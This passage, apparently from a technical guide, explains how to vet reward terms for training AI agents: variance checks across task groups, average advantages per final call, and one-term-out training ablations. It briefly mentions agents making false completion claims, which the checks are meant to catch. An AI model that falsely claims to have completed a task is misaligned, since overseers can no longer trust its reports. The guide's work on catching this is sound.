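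The next check is whether each reward term varies within a group of runs on the same task, with separate counts for tasks that always fail, tasks with mixed results and tasks that always succeed. The designer can remove a term that never varies. A term needs more attention if it varies mostly on tasks where every run has the same outcome. For example, if 60 of 100 tasks always fail, 30 have mixed results, and an early-exit penalty varies in 45 of the 60, the penalty would determine the direction of training on more tasks than the completion reward does. The designer could then replace some of the hard tasks, drop the groups without a success, or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

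Finally, the designer should compute the advantages exactly as the training software will, and average them for each type of final call. Correct claims should have a positive average, and false claims should have a lower average than surrenders. This check would have exposed the problem with lookups in the airline experiment. It is worth repeating on fresh runs during training, since a reward term that hardly varied at the start may dominate once the agent's success rate changes.

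### Removing terms one at a time

Recorded runs can't show how the agent will respond to a reward, so the last test is a set of short training runs. One setting uses the completion reward alone, one uses the full reward, and the others each remove one term from the full reward, which avoids the ambiguity in Shi and colleagues' comparison.

Each setting needs several training runs. In a pilot with one run per setting, Li and Shi found that progress credit made training 2.4 times as fast, but the effect reversed when they repeated the same configuration. An effect of the learning rate can also look like an effect of the reward, as it did in the airline experiment, so it is worth trying at least two rates for every setting. At a success rate of about 75%, each setting also needs roughly 600 test runs before a five-point difference is twice the sampling error, and that doesn't allow for variation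 between training runs.

The comparison should use the success rate, the number of false completions and the share of runs that hit a limit. Average reward is unsuitable because removing a penalty raises it even if the agent's behavior doesn't change. If removing a term makes none of the three measures worse, the designer can leave it out.

Some reward terms exist only to correct others, so the designer should repeat the comparison after removing each term. For instance, in the reward used by Xia and colleagues, the penalty for unused budget might become unnecessary if the designer could drop the penalty for overspending.
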